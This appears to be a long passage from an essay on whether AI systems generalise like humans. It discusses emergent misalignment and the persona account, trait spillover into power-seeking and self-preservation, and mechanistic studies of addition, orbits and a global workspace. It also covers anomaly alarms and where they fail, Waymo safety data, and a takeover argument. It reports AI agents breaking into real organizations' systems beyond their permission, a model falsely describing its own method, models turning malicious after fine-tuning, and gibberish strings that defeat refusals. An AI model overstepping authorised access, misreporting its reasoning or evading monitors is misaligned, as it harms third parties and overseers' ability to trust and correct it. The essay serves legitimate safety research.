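The percentages depend heavily on which questions researchers ask, so they don't estimate how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. Because different training sets can make a model misaligned in different ways, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes a more careful measurement that records how far fine-tuning changes each of eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and pairs every harmful training set with a harmless one. The paper also says the cause of the broad effect is still contested.

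### The model as a cast of characters

The leading explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and that fine-tuning changes which of them it plays. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set this out in *The Persona Selection Model*. To predict the next line of a novel or a forum argument, a base model has to represent what the speaker wants, believes and tends to do. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and most of an AI assistant's behaviour follows from that character's traits. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the idea predates their paper.

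On this view, each training example is evidence about the Assistant. Suppose the model initially assigns a 1 per cent probability to the Assistant being malicious, and malicious programmers slip in a flaw ten times as often as honest ones. Three flawed replies then raise the odds from 1:99 to 1,000:99, or about 91 per cent. If the user asked for the flaw, an honest programmer would be as likely to supply it as a malicious one, so the odds do not change. This accounts for the result of the control with the security lesson. Marks and colleagues think the evidence does not support a strict version of the idea, in which fine-tuning only updates such probabilities.

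Researchers fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then said that the United States had 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might. Emergent misalignment also appeared when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, which suggests that the malicious characters come from the pretraining text and not from post-training. Researchers have found directions in models' internal activity that correspond to such characters and affect the misalignment.

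The explanation is less definite than the calculation makes it seem. Insecure code can also come from careless programmers, whose carelessness gives them no reason to want humans enslaved. The explanation accounts for past results better than it predicts new ones unless we know which characters a model already represents and how readily it moves to each, since predicting how the model will change requires both.

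Even if this explanation is right, it supports a weaker kind of likeness than cognitive emulation needs. A security teacher can write thousands of flawed programs without starting to recommend murder. Writing sabotaged code does not make a person nasty overnight, even if people who do it may well be nastier on average than people who do not. Fine-tuning seems to have turned this difference between people into a change within one system. So each character may make human-like choices, while the switch from one to another is unlike anything a supervisor has seen in an employee.

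### Behaviour that fits no character

Some language model behaviour does not look like any person's. Models that can solve advanced mathematics problems have also stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself. Researchers can also search for strings of apparent gibberish that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, and it is hard to imagine a character who would find such a string persuasive.

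Marks and colleagues reply that an author with a poor grasp of physics will write a physicist who makes mistakes. In their view, the model is still portraying a human-like Assistant but cannot do it well, and the gibberish disrupts the portrayal much as getting the author drunk would. This is plausible for the arithmetic. But if human-like behaviour counts as support for the explanation and strange behaviour counts as bad execution, very little could count against it. The distinction also matters little to users, since the wrong dose of a drug can harm a patient even if the model recommending it was portraying a careful nurse.

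One of their experiments is harder to explain this way. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks, a probability puzzle and a plan to poison a city's water. Although the model was completing the user's words, not the Assistant's, it gave an 88 per cent probability to the side that led to the puzzle and 1 per cent to the other. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model mostly gave the two sides about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences apparently affected how the model predicted the user's coin toss.

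A model can play only human-like characters and still not behave like a human overall. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither character is dishonest, but the system still deceives the user, and examining Alice's character would not reveal the deception.

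They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains, and expect that much more post-training could make this explanation less accurate. It is also least useful in situations that no person has been in. They note that fiction rarely includes characters who are comfortable having no lasting memory or can coordinate with many copies of themselves, and suggest adding such characters to the training text. A hospital assistant whose memory disappears at midnight would then act on an invented example, which specifies acceptable conduct more than it predicts what people do.

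### Forecasting how a trait will spread

If models change as human characters do, knowledge of human personality should help predict the changes. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested this method and several others in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether anyone can predict how training will affect behavior in new situations.

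Researchers tried to strengthen 24 traits in language models, including agreeableness, narcissism, risk-taking, power-seeking, self-preservation, compliance with harmful requests, and a tendency to claim sentience. They used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base model, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. For each trait, they used up to four methods: describing the trait in the model's instructions, showing the model eight examples, fine-tuning it on 50 examples, and rewarding it for showing the trait. Another language model then scored the altered model's answers to at least 100 new questions on all 24 traits.

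Strengthening one trait can also change another, an effect the researchers call spillover. Spillover was typically about a quarter of the size of the effect on the intended trait. The researchers scored each forecast by its rank correlation with the measured spillover, which is 1 if the forecast puts all the changes in the right order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The table gives the results for fine-tuning on trait A and measuring trait B.

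| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Instructions asking the same model to show A | 0.58 |
| Average effect on B of fine-tuning the same model for other traits | 0.58 |
| Rewarding the same model for A | 0.42 |
| Best forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on examples of no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
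| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| Effect on A of fine-tuning for B | 0.18 |

The third row is the important baseline because it ignores which trait the researchers were training. It still did as well as giving the same model instructions, and far better than human psychology. Much of the change from fine-tuning these models is therefore a general drift that doesn't depend on the trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, the drift was largely back towards the base model. Whichever trait the researchers trained, the model tended to care less about the user, refuse fewer harmful requests and claim sentience more. Apparently, almost any further training weakens some of the behaviour that post-training added.

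The comparison slightly disadvantages the psychological forecast, because the baseline uses results from fine-tuning the same model on other traits and the forecast uses no fine-tuning results. A better test would subtract the drift and compare how well each method predicts what remains, which the correlations in the table do not do. Claude Opus 5.5 also produced the forecast from a written summary of personality research, with weights it set by hand, rather than directly from data on people.

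Hunter and colleagues say that psychology captures roughly half of the predictable signal, because the models correlate with one another at only 0.69. That estimate compares the correlations directly. Squaring them first, as is usual when estimating how much of the variation a predictor explains, gives about a fifth.

Psychology-based forecasts of spillover were most accurate for traits with obvious human counterparts. For example, the correlations for narcissism and power-seeking were between 0.49 and 0.71, compared with −0.14 for self-preservation. A statistical analysis also found the same three clusters of traits in all three models. One cluster groups narcissism with power-seeking and risk-taking, much as a psychologist might expect.

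Some results reversed the human pattern. Fine-tuning the models to be cooperative made them less agreeable and less caring towards users, both by about half a standard deviation, and more willing to help with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations. This may be because the examples also taught the models to go along with whatever somebody proposed. The researchers acknowledge that no set of examples shows only one trait. Fine-tuning the models to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, the largest effect of a seemingly harmless trait on a worrying one.

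Correlations between human traits are the same in both directions, so they cannot predict when training will have a much stronger effect in one direction than the other. For example, fine-tuning for humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, almost exactly as predicted, but fine-tuning for narcissism barely changed humility.

Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona account is on the right track but far from complete. It does not explain why fine-tuning a model on examples of a trait and rewarding it for the same trait have such different side effects. Their evidence is also limited, because they ran each combination once, used a single model as the judge for all the main results, and left out 24 of the 240 main runs in which the intended trait barely changed. All the experiments on later training show only how particular models changed under particular training. If a model behaves differently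 when it detects a test, these experiments are weaker evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use.

The most useful result may be in the first row of the table, which shows that models of different sizes, from different developers, changed in similar ways when they received the same training. A developer could therefore try a planned fine-tuning on a cheap model first. This test could help predict changes without explaining them, and only in traits that somebody has thought to measure. A correlation of 0.71 leaves about half the variation unexplained, which is too much where a single bad surprise would be serious, so Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety evaluations after any fine-tuning, however harmless its purpose.

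## What looking inside a system adds

Hunter and colleagues could only measure traits that somebody had thought to test for, and every behavioural test has the same limit. But if two systems follow rules that agree on all the tests and differ elsewhere, something inside the systems must differ too. Even an exception that never comes up in testing, like the lie that Arvan's imagined model would tell only once it gained power, needs some internal mechanism to produce it. Researchers who could find that mechanism would know about the exception before it mattered.

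Researchers have much better access to a learned system than to a person. They can record all of its internal activity, change any part of it, and rerun the system from the same starting point. But they can only learn about new situations from this through an inference that can fail at several points.

### From a mechanism to a new input

The inference runs as follows:

1. Researchers find a mechanism inside the system that would produce the behaviour seen in tests.
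2. They show that this mechanism causes the behaviour, usually by changing part of it and correctly predicting how the output will change.
3. They show that the same mechanism will determine the output on the new inputs.
4. They work through the mechanism for a new input and get a human-like answer.
5. Therefore the system will give a human-like answer there.

Researchers often search a network with a probe, a simple formula that they fit to predict some fact from the network's internal activity. In the classifier that recognizes cows by the grass, a probe might well recover the animal's outline, because a network can carry information without using it. Changing the activity that encodes the outline would leave the label the same, which would show that the classifier doesn't use the outline.

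Suppose instead that the outline does determine the label in ordinary photographs. A large area of sand might still activate some other part of the network that overrides the outline. This is the hardest failure to exclude, because most methods examine the network's activity on inputs that the researchers supply, so they miss any part that is inactive on all of those inputs. That part is still present in the parameters, but they are very hard to interpret without examples of inputs that activate it.

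So inspection also depends on which inputs somebody thought to try. Its advantage is that once we know a mechanism, we can use it to predict behavior on other inputs. For example, someone who knows that a child never carries when adding can predict the child's answer to 147 + 238 without asking.

### How a language model adds two numbers

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They broke the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that each tend to have one recognizable meaning, and estimated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

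Researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One path estimated the sum by combining something near 36 with something near 60 to get a result near 92. The other used only the last digits and worked like a table with an entry for each pair. The entry for 6 and 9 gave a final digit of 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95.

Neither path is enough alone, but together they give the right answer even when the approximate path is slightly off. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the approximate path's error only has to be below 5, and here it was 3.

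When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Nothing in its internal activity corresponded to this method. According to the researchers, the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do arithmetic through parameter changes that reduced the training loss, so its explanations need not match how it calculates.

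The model's answers match those of a person who adds correctly. The study did not compare their errors, but the model's mechanism suggests how they might differ. A person who forgets to carry from the units gets an answer that is ten too low, and only in sums that need a carry. If the model's approximate path were off by more than 5, its answer would also be wrong by ten, but it could be too high, and the error could occur in a sum that needs no carry. A teacher who knew only how children go wrong would check the sums that need a carry and could miss the model's errors in other sums.

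The internal representations are partly familiar. Many people have also memorized the sums of single digits, and people can estimate the size of a sum before working it out. The mechanism differs from the one taught in school, but that doesn't rule out that some people add this way, since Newell pointed out that people use several methods.

The model describes its own method as most people would, but the description is false, so only its wording is human-like. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026) compare this to well-documented cases in which people invent explanations of their own thinking, though they note that the evidence for the parallel in models is still thin. If they are right, unreliable self-reports are themselves a human trait, but asking a model about its mechanism still cannot verify that mechanism.

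The study also provides some evidence about new inputs. The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text that did not ask for a sum. In one case, the text listed astronomical measurements, and the model had to predict the minute at which an observation would end. The observation had started at minute 6, and earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted 45. In another case, the model was completing a citation from a journal whose publication year equals the volume number plus 1959. For volume 36, it predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

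This is good evidence that one mechanism operates in very different contexts and causes the output there. But the researchers couldn't explain how the model recognizes that a citation calls for addition. In an unfamiliar kind of document the model might not recognize this, and then even a perfect understanding of how it adds wouldn't let us predict its answer.

### Failures predicted from the inside

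Knowledge of a mechanism has helped researchers find failures that random testing would tend to miss. Language models write a sum from left to right, so each digit has to include any carry from digits that have not been written yet. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found in *The Lookahead Limitation* that the models they studied look only one digit ahead.

To find the first digit of 147 + 255 = 402, a model that looks only one column ahead adds 1 and 2 and checks whether the next column produces a carry. That column is 4 + 5 = 9, which produces a carry only if the units column does. The model doesn't check the units column, so it may write 3 instead of 4. Two random digits add up to 9 only one time in ten, so the shortcut works fairly well for two numbers. It fails with three or more numbers because the carries are more complicated. Baeumel and colleagues report that the models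 went wrong precisely where one digit of lookahead is insufficient.

*Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) describes a similar success on a much smaller scale. An analysis of a small network trained to add predicted that it would do badly on a rare kind of sum, and an experiment confirmed this.

Such cases can be very rare. In 55555 + 44445, a carry passes through every column. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) estimates that 20 in a million sums do this, though the rate is 45 in a million if all digits are equally likely. Even at the higher rate, a random test of 10,000 sums has a 64 per cent chance of containing none. Someone who knows how the network handles carries would try this sum first.

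Addition is an easy subject for this kind of work because everyone agrees on the right answer and on which cases are hard. With human behaviour, researchers might understand a mechanism well and still not know whether it would do what a human would do in a new situation.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Planetary motion is a useful test of whether accurate prediction requires the right mechanism, because astronomers predicted it accurately without knowing the mechanism. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses do not cover.

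In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions on systems it had not seen were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

They then fine-tuned it to report the force on each planet instead. They supplied 1 per cent of the true forces for our own solar system, and the network estimated the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it to report the magnitude of the force in 10,000 solar systems and ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. None was Newton's, and three left out the distance between the bodies. The same program found the correct law when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the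 search method did not cause the failure.

This was a behavioural test, even though its purpose was to find out what the network had learned. Vafa and colleagues doubted that inspecting the network would settle this. If a probe can recover several descriptions of a situation from a network's activity, it can't show which one the network uses. Fine-tuning on a little new data shows which description the network generalises from, and so measures its inductive bias directly, which ordinary test results cannot do.

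In the board game Othello, the same researchers found a possible reason for the failure. They took networks that could predict legal moves and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The original training had required only the moves, so the networks apparently merged positions with the same legal moves.

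An imitation learner could also fail to separate people's different reasons for the same action. Shop assistants might refuse a late refund because the rules forbid it or because the till is empty. A model trained on their refusals can imitate them without distinguishing the two reasons as long as the rules stay the same. If the manager starts allowing late refunds, the model must distinguish them to predict when assistants will still refuse.

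A network that does poorly after fine-tuning may still have learned the law, but in a form that a little training could not reach. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to the original network's design. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which symbols stood for nearby values, and it learned this imperfectly. The researchers gave their own networks ordinary numbers instead, with some noise added during training, and varied how many past positions each network received.

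Two positions are enough in principle, because together they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. If Δt is a short interval and a is the acceleration due to gravity, then

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + a · Δt².

Networks that saw only two positions seem to have learned something like this. A probe recovered the force from their activity with an R² of about 0.999. In networks that saw 100 positions, the probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force less well, with an R² of about 0.9. The ellipse-fitting networks also predicted more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise.

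A developer who chose between these networks by accuracy would therefore pick the one that had not learned the force law. The difference would show if a collision knocked a planet into a new orbit. The force-based network would need only two positions from after the collision, while most of the other network's 100 positions would still come from the old ellipse. Liu and colleagues expect that only force-based networks would cope with radically new situations, but they did not test this.

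They also used probes without intervening on the network, so they showed that the force was present but not that the network used it. A probe scored 0.9 for force in a network that apparently fits ellipses, so these scores should be interpreted with caution.

### Similar representations, different computations

Researchers cannot read a person's parameters, so they usually compare the internals of people and models indirectly. In a popular method called representational similarity analysis, they show both the same set of items, such as pictures, and measure how far apart each pair of items is in each system. The model's distances are between patterns of activity, while people's come from brain recordings or from judgements of how alike two items are. The correlation between the two lists of distances measures how similar the representations are. The method is popular because researchers don't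 have to decide which part of a brain corresponds to which part of a network.

A close relative is centred kernel alignment. If Kᵢⱼ is the similarity of items i and j in one system, and Lᵢⱼ is their similarity in the other (both adjusted so that they average zero across each row and column), then

alignment = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

It equals 1 if the two sets of similarities are the same apart from scale.

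Both measures depend heavily on which items we choose. Suppose we show two cows on grass and two boats at sea to a person who sorts them by object and to a network that sorts them by background. Both group the cows together and the boats together, so the correlation is 1. If we add a cow standing in front of the sea, the person groups it with the cows and the network groups it with the boats, and the correlation over the ten pairs of pictures falls to 0.17. The original score was high only because objects and backgrounds went together in the pictures, as they do in most training data.

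Two systems can also represent items identically but process them differently. The child who drops the carry and the device that works from the left both store separate digits, so their representations would match perfectly, but they add the digits in different orders. Fine-tuning a network on human similarity judgements, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did, directly raises scores for how closely its representations match people's, but doesn't by itself determine how the network uses them.

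Finally, the scores depend mainly on whatever accounts for most of the variation in activity, which may not be what matters most for behaviour. A detailed recent study of a language model's internals found an example of this.

### A workspace inside language models

People have access to only a small part of what their brains do. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader who can notice a plan about where to go shopping, but not the circuits that adjust their posture. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, explains this with a shared store of limited capacity. Many specialized processes run separately and automatically, and the few pieces of information that enter the store become available to all of them for speech, planning and reasoning.

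Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They began with what a model is able to put into words. For each layer of the network, they calculated how a small change in activity there would affect the final layer, at the same point in the text and at later ones, and averaged this over a thousand passages:

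J = average of ∂(final activity)/∂(activity at this layer).

J, combined with the step that turns final activity into words, gives one direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. Activity along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to write "spider" at some point, on average across many contexts. Averaging removes effects specific to one passage.

These directions affected much more than the words the model was about to write. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider without writing the word. The researchers found "spider" in the middle layers, swapped it for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps in Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the answer as intended in 70 per cent of 50 such questions.

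Another experiment separated reasoning from routine processing. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal activity. The model then named French as the language of the passage and gave Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when the researchers asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Without the swap, a probe would have found "Spanish" in the activity during both tasks, even though it affected only the model's answers about the language and author.

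The workspace directions accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity. In a test on 90 two-step questions, the researchers split the representation of the unspoken intermediate idea into the part inside the workspace and the larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the outside part changed it in 28 per cent, but in only 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the change from re-entering the workspace. A person and a model could therefore score very highly on representational similarity but still differ in the small part used for reasoning.

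Dehaene and Naccache, who developed the neuroscientific version of the theory, consider the finding a landmark and list many parallels with the brain. They have some stake in the result, since it supports their theory. According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the company invited their commentary, and they report that the study was still changing, partly in response to their questions.

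The finding suggests that models, like people, handle deliberate reasoning separately from routine processing. This is evidence that their mechanisms are human-like, but only in overall organization. We can infer little from it about choices or errors. A cautious person and a reckless one presumably both have a workspace, so knowing this would not help predict how either will behave.

Brains and language models are also organized differently, in ways that affect behaviour. The brain sustains a thought through loops of activity, and what it held a moment ago fades within seconds. A language model processes each word in a single pass through its layers but can retrieve what it computed at any earlier point in the text. This retrieval may help explain why Centaur could recall 256 digits. The model's workspace also seems to be organized around words, whereas people think in images and intended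 movements as well.

Dehaene and Naccache suggest that models, like people, may be able to report on slow, step-by-step reasoning but not on automatic processing. This fits the workspace results, in which the intermediate values of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 and 42, appeared in order before the answer, 49. If Dehaene and Naccache are right, a model's self-reports would be more trustworthy about the intermediate results of a long calculation than about how it adds two digits. Nobody has yet shown how to tell in advance which tasks use the workspace.

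### What a proof from mechanism would need

Understanding a system's mechanism could in principle support a guarantee that holds wherever the cases come from, unlike the bound from n successful tests. For example, a proof about how a network adds can cover every pair of numbers, however rare.

Researchers can prove that a network adds correctly without understanding how it works by testing it on every possible pair of inputs. There are 10¹⁰ pairs of numbers with up to five digits, which would take under three hours to test at a million sums per second. With up to ten digits, there are 10²⁰ pairs, which would take about three million years. But if researchers can show that each digit of the answer depends only on the two digits in that column and whether there is a carry into it, then each column has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, and 2,000 checks cover all ten columns.

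Real networks follow such a description only approximately, so a proof has to bound the effect of the leftover parts. Suppose the mechanism scores the correct digit at least 3 points above any other, and 100 leftover parts can each change that gap by up to 0.05. In the worst case they reduce it by 5, which is more than 3, so the proof fails. The network may still be right every time because the leftover effects mostly cancel, but proving this requires understanding those parts too.

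In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues derived proofs of accuracy from the mechanisms of single-layer networks trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and that a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a tighter bound on accuracy. A main difficulty was that small unexplained errors accumulated.

In this field, "verified" sometimes means supported by experiment rather than proved. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* uses the term for a group of connected neurons when there is empirical evidence that the group reliably and causally contributes to the output in an understandable way. This standard is reasonable, but it doesn't limit how often the network can fail.

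The orbit network, with 109 million parameters, is small compared with a modern language model, but no proof derived from a mechanism seems to exist for a network even that large. A bigger problem here is that a proof needs a specification, and nobody has written one for cases like the hospital assistant whose memory disappears at midnight.

### Several explanations of one network

Critics of this approach object that one network may have several equally good explanations. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes three mid-sized language models that represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a corkscrew, and add by rotation. This account looks quite unlike the two paths in Claude. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, explains that the helix combines a straight line with several repeating cycles, including one of length ten for the last digit.

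On a cycle of length ten, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so six is 216 degrees and nine is 324 degrees. They add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. So the cycle gives the last digit of the sum, and the straight line could give its approximate size.

The two accounts may therefore describe much the same process in different terms, although they concern different models. But they predict different effects from damage. If the model uses a table, deleting the entry for 6 and 9 should leave 7 + 8 unaffected. If all sums share one rotation, damaging it should affect both sums.

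Sometimes no such experiment distinguishes the candidates. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched very small networks exhaustively and found many explanations of the same network that passed the usual tests. If this happens in such small networks, researchers who find one satisfying explanation of a large network have no reason to think it is the only one.

This objection is serious for anyone claiming that a system shares a human mechanism. It is less serious for predicting behaviour, which only requires the explanations that survive the tests to agree about the new situation. If they all imply that the assistant will tell the patient about the erasure, it doesn't matter which is correct. If they disagree, researchers know which case to try next and can usually run the network on it. The method is weakest when researchers cannot safely create the situation, such as real control of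 a power grid, and have to rely on a simulation that the system may process differently.

The second objection is that finding mechanisms takes too much computation. A network with only 100 parts has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible subsets, any of which might be the circuit responsible for a behaviour. Federico Adolfi and colleagues showed in 2024 that many versions of this search are intractable, some even when an approximate answer is acceptable.

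Guerzhoy's reply about learning also applies here, because trained networks may have enough structure to make the search easier than in the worst case. Researchers have found circuits for addition, and they don't need the smallest circuit to make a useful prediction. They might also build networks that are easier to understand, as in the cognitive emulation proposal. Liu and colleagues obtained a different mechanism by changing how many positions the network could see.

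This reply works better for finding a mechanism than for ruling others out. A successful search shows that a mechanism exists. But inferring from that mechanism how the system will behave on new inputs also requires showing that no other mechanism will take over. A failed search supports that claim only if researchers can be confident that they would have found such a mechanism, and they have little reason for confidence when the search space is vast.

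### An alarm for unfamiliar processing

Developers who can't prove how a system will behave could still try to notice when it is doing something unusual. They would record its internal activity on familiar cases and raise an alarm when later activity looks different. If h is the activity on a new input, μ is the average activity on familiar inputs and Σ describes how that activity usually varies, a common measure of the difference is

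d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

The measure d is large when a deviation is large compared with the usual variation in that direction. When d passes a threshold, the system could stop and refer the case to a person. The cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed also refers cases to a person, but it does so with a guarantee under stated assumptions, and an alarm based on d has no such guarantee.

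Suppose a hospital's assistant has 10,000 conversations a day and one of them is unlike its training. If the alarm detects 90 per cent of such cases and also goes off in 1 per cent of ordinary ones, staff will receive about 101 alarms a day, and about one will be real. They could probably handle that many, but after a month of false alarms they might stop reading them carefully.

The alarm would also miss failures in which the system shows no unfamiliar activity because it has not detected anything new, and these may be the most dangerous. A network that mistakes a cow on a beach for a boat at sea may process the picture as it would any picture of a boat at sea. The ellipse-fitting network might likewise show nothing unusual while it continued an orbit that no longer applied.

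The workspace contains words, so reading it could add information that a distance cannot. When Claude received fabricated search results, words such as "fake" and "injection" appeared in its workspace, though Claude didn't necessarily mention the problem in its answer. The calculation takes little enough compute to run on every conversation, but Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that it is sufficient for monitoring. A harmful habit that training had made automatic might bypass the workspace, and a plan might involve an idea that no single word in the vocabulary expresses.

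Developers can at least measure how well an alarm works by leaving several kinds of situation out of the training data, as in the test with 300 systems, and counting how often the alarm goes off before the system departs from human behaviour in them. An alarm that caught nearly all such departures would be worth installing even without a theory of why it worked. The result would still apply only to the kinds of situation that developers had thought to leave out. They would also have to repeat the test after any further training, because training can change the activity that the alarm has learned to treat as normal.

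## Systems in use, and how human-like is enough

A system in use encounters situations that its developers did not think to hold out of training. Driverless cars have the longest public record of this, because they drive among humans and American regulators require their operators to report crashes. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026.

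Waymo compares its crash count with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same parts of the same cities.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |

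The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes, and the intervals are calculated from the counts. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's own crashes but treat the human figures as exact, although they are not. An official estimate is that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police. Waymo raises the human figure for reported injuries to account for this but does not adjust the other two, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

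Waymo does this analysis itself, though outsiders can download the crash reports and check it. Its researchers also published a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, which found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Insurance claims show a similar reduction. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving the newest cars, with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so better equipment explains little of the difference.

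The record also includes some new conditions. Waymo reports that over their first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, its cars had 86 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and no serious ones, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. The lower rate of injury crashes is good evidence, but the lack of serious ones is very weak evidence, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30 per cent chance of having none over that distance. A new American city is also a mild change for a car that has driven in several others.

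### Safer than people, but not in the way people are safe

Waymo's cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a preprint on the mix of crash types, points out that if the rate of one type falls by more than the total, that type becomes a smaller share of all crashes. In Waymo's figures, collisions between vehicles at intersections make up about 41 per cent of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and 9 per cent of Waymo's. Rear-end collisions make up 17 per cent of the human crashes and 53 per cent of Waymo's. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so in many of the rear-end collisions a person may have driven into the back of its car.

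Some of this difference is plainly desirable. Waymo estimated that human drivers would have had 72 single-vehicle crashes that injured someone, while its own cars had two. People have such crashes partly because they drink, speed or fall asleep. A driving system can therefore be much safer than people because its pattern of errors differs from theirs.

However, as with the rare photographs of cows on beaches, a good average can hide a situation that the system always gets wrong. Suppose that some arrangement of roadworks came up once every 90 million miles, and that a Waymo car always crashed badly there while people never did. That would produce three serious crashes in 271 million miles, the same number that Waymo had. The car would still be 95 per cent safer than people overall.

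The crash figures also leave out failures that hurt nobody. Suppose a power cut turns off the traffic lights across a city. Most human drivers would treat each junction as an all-way stop and take turns. A driverless car that couldn't interpret the junction clearly might stop and send a question to remote staff. If hundreds of cars did this at once, staff would respond late and the cars would block the road.

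This is a practical difficulty for any system that refers unfamiliar cases to a person, including the cautious imitator with its proven guarantee. Developers might hire enough staff for the usual number of requests, but a power cut can cause cars across the city to request help in the same hour.

A school bus that has stopped for children is a more dangerous case. Some human drivers pass one illegally, but most wait, and a driver who has just been fined will probably be more careful next time. The cars in a fleet all run much the same software, so a mistake about school buses could recur all over a city until engineers found the cause. A successful repair also reaches every car, whereas no instructor can correct every human driver at once.

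AI agents that work on computers have a much shorter record, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into the systems of real organizations during security tests. A human tester would have understood that permission to attack a practice target does not cover a company that never agreed to be tested.

### From alien motives to catastrophe

When a car or a software agent fails, people can usually stop it before it does more harm. A much more capable system might do something that nobody could reverse. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this is what will happen if developers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Joe Carlsmith's December 2025 talk reconstructs their argument as follows:

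1. AIs built with such methods will end up with a tangle of strange, alien motives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training and testing.
2. What these AIs most want will be a world that people would consider basically worthless.
3. Once such AIs are superintelligent, they will be powerful enough to seize control of the world and reshape it to suit their own motives.
4. Therefore, if anyone builds superintelligence this way, it will take over and create a world of almost no value to people.

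The first premise concerns behaviour outside the training distribution. The AI's motives fit everything that training rewarded, and the difference appears when the AI has new options. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare this with human evolution, as does their colleague Max Harms in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, and for most of history a desire for sex served that end well enough. Then people invented contraception, which let them satisfy the desire without having children.

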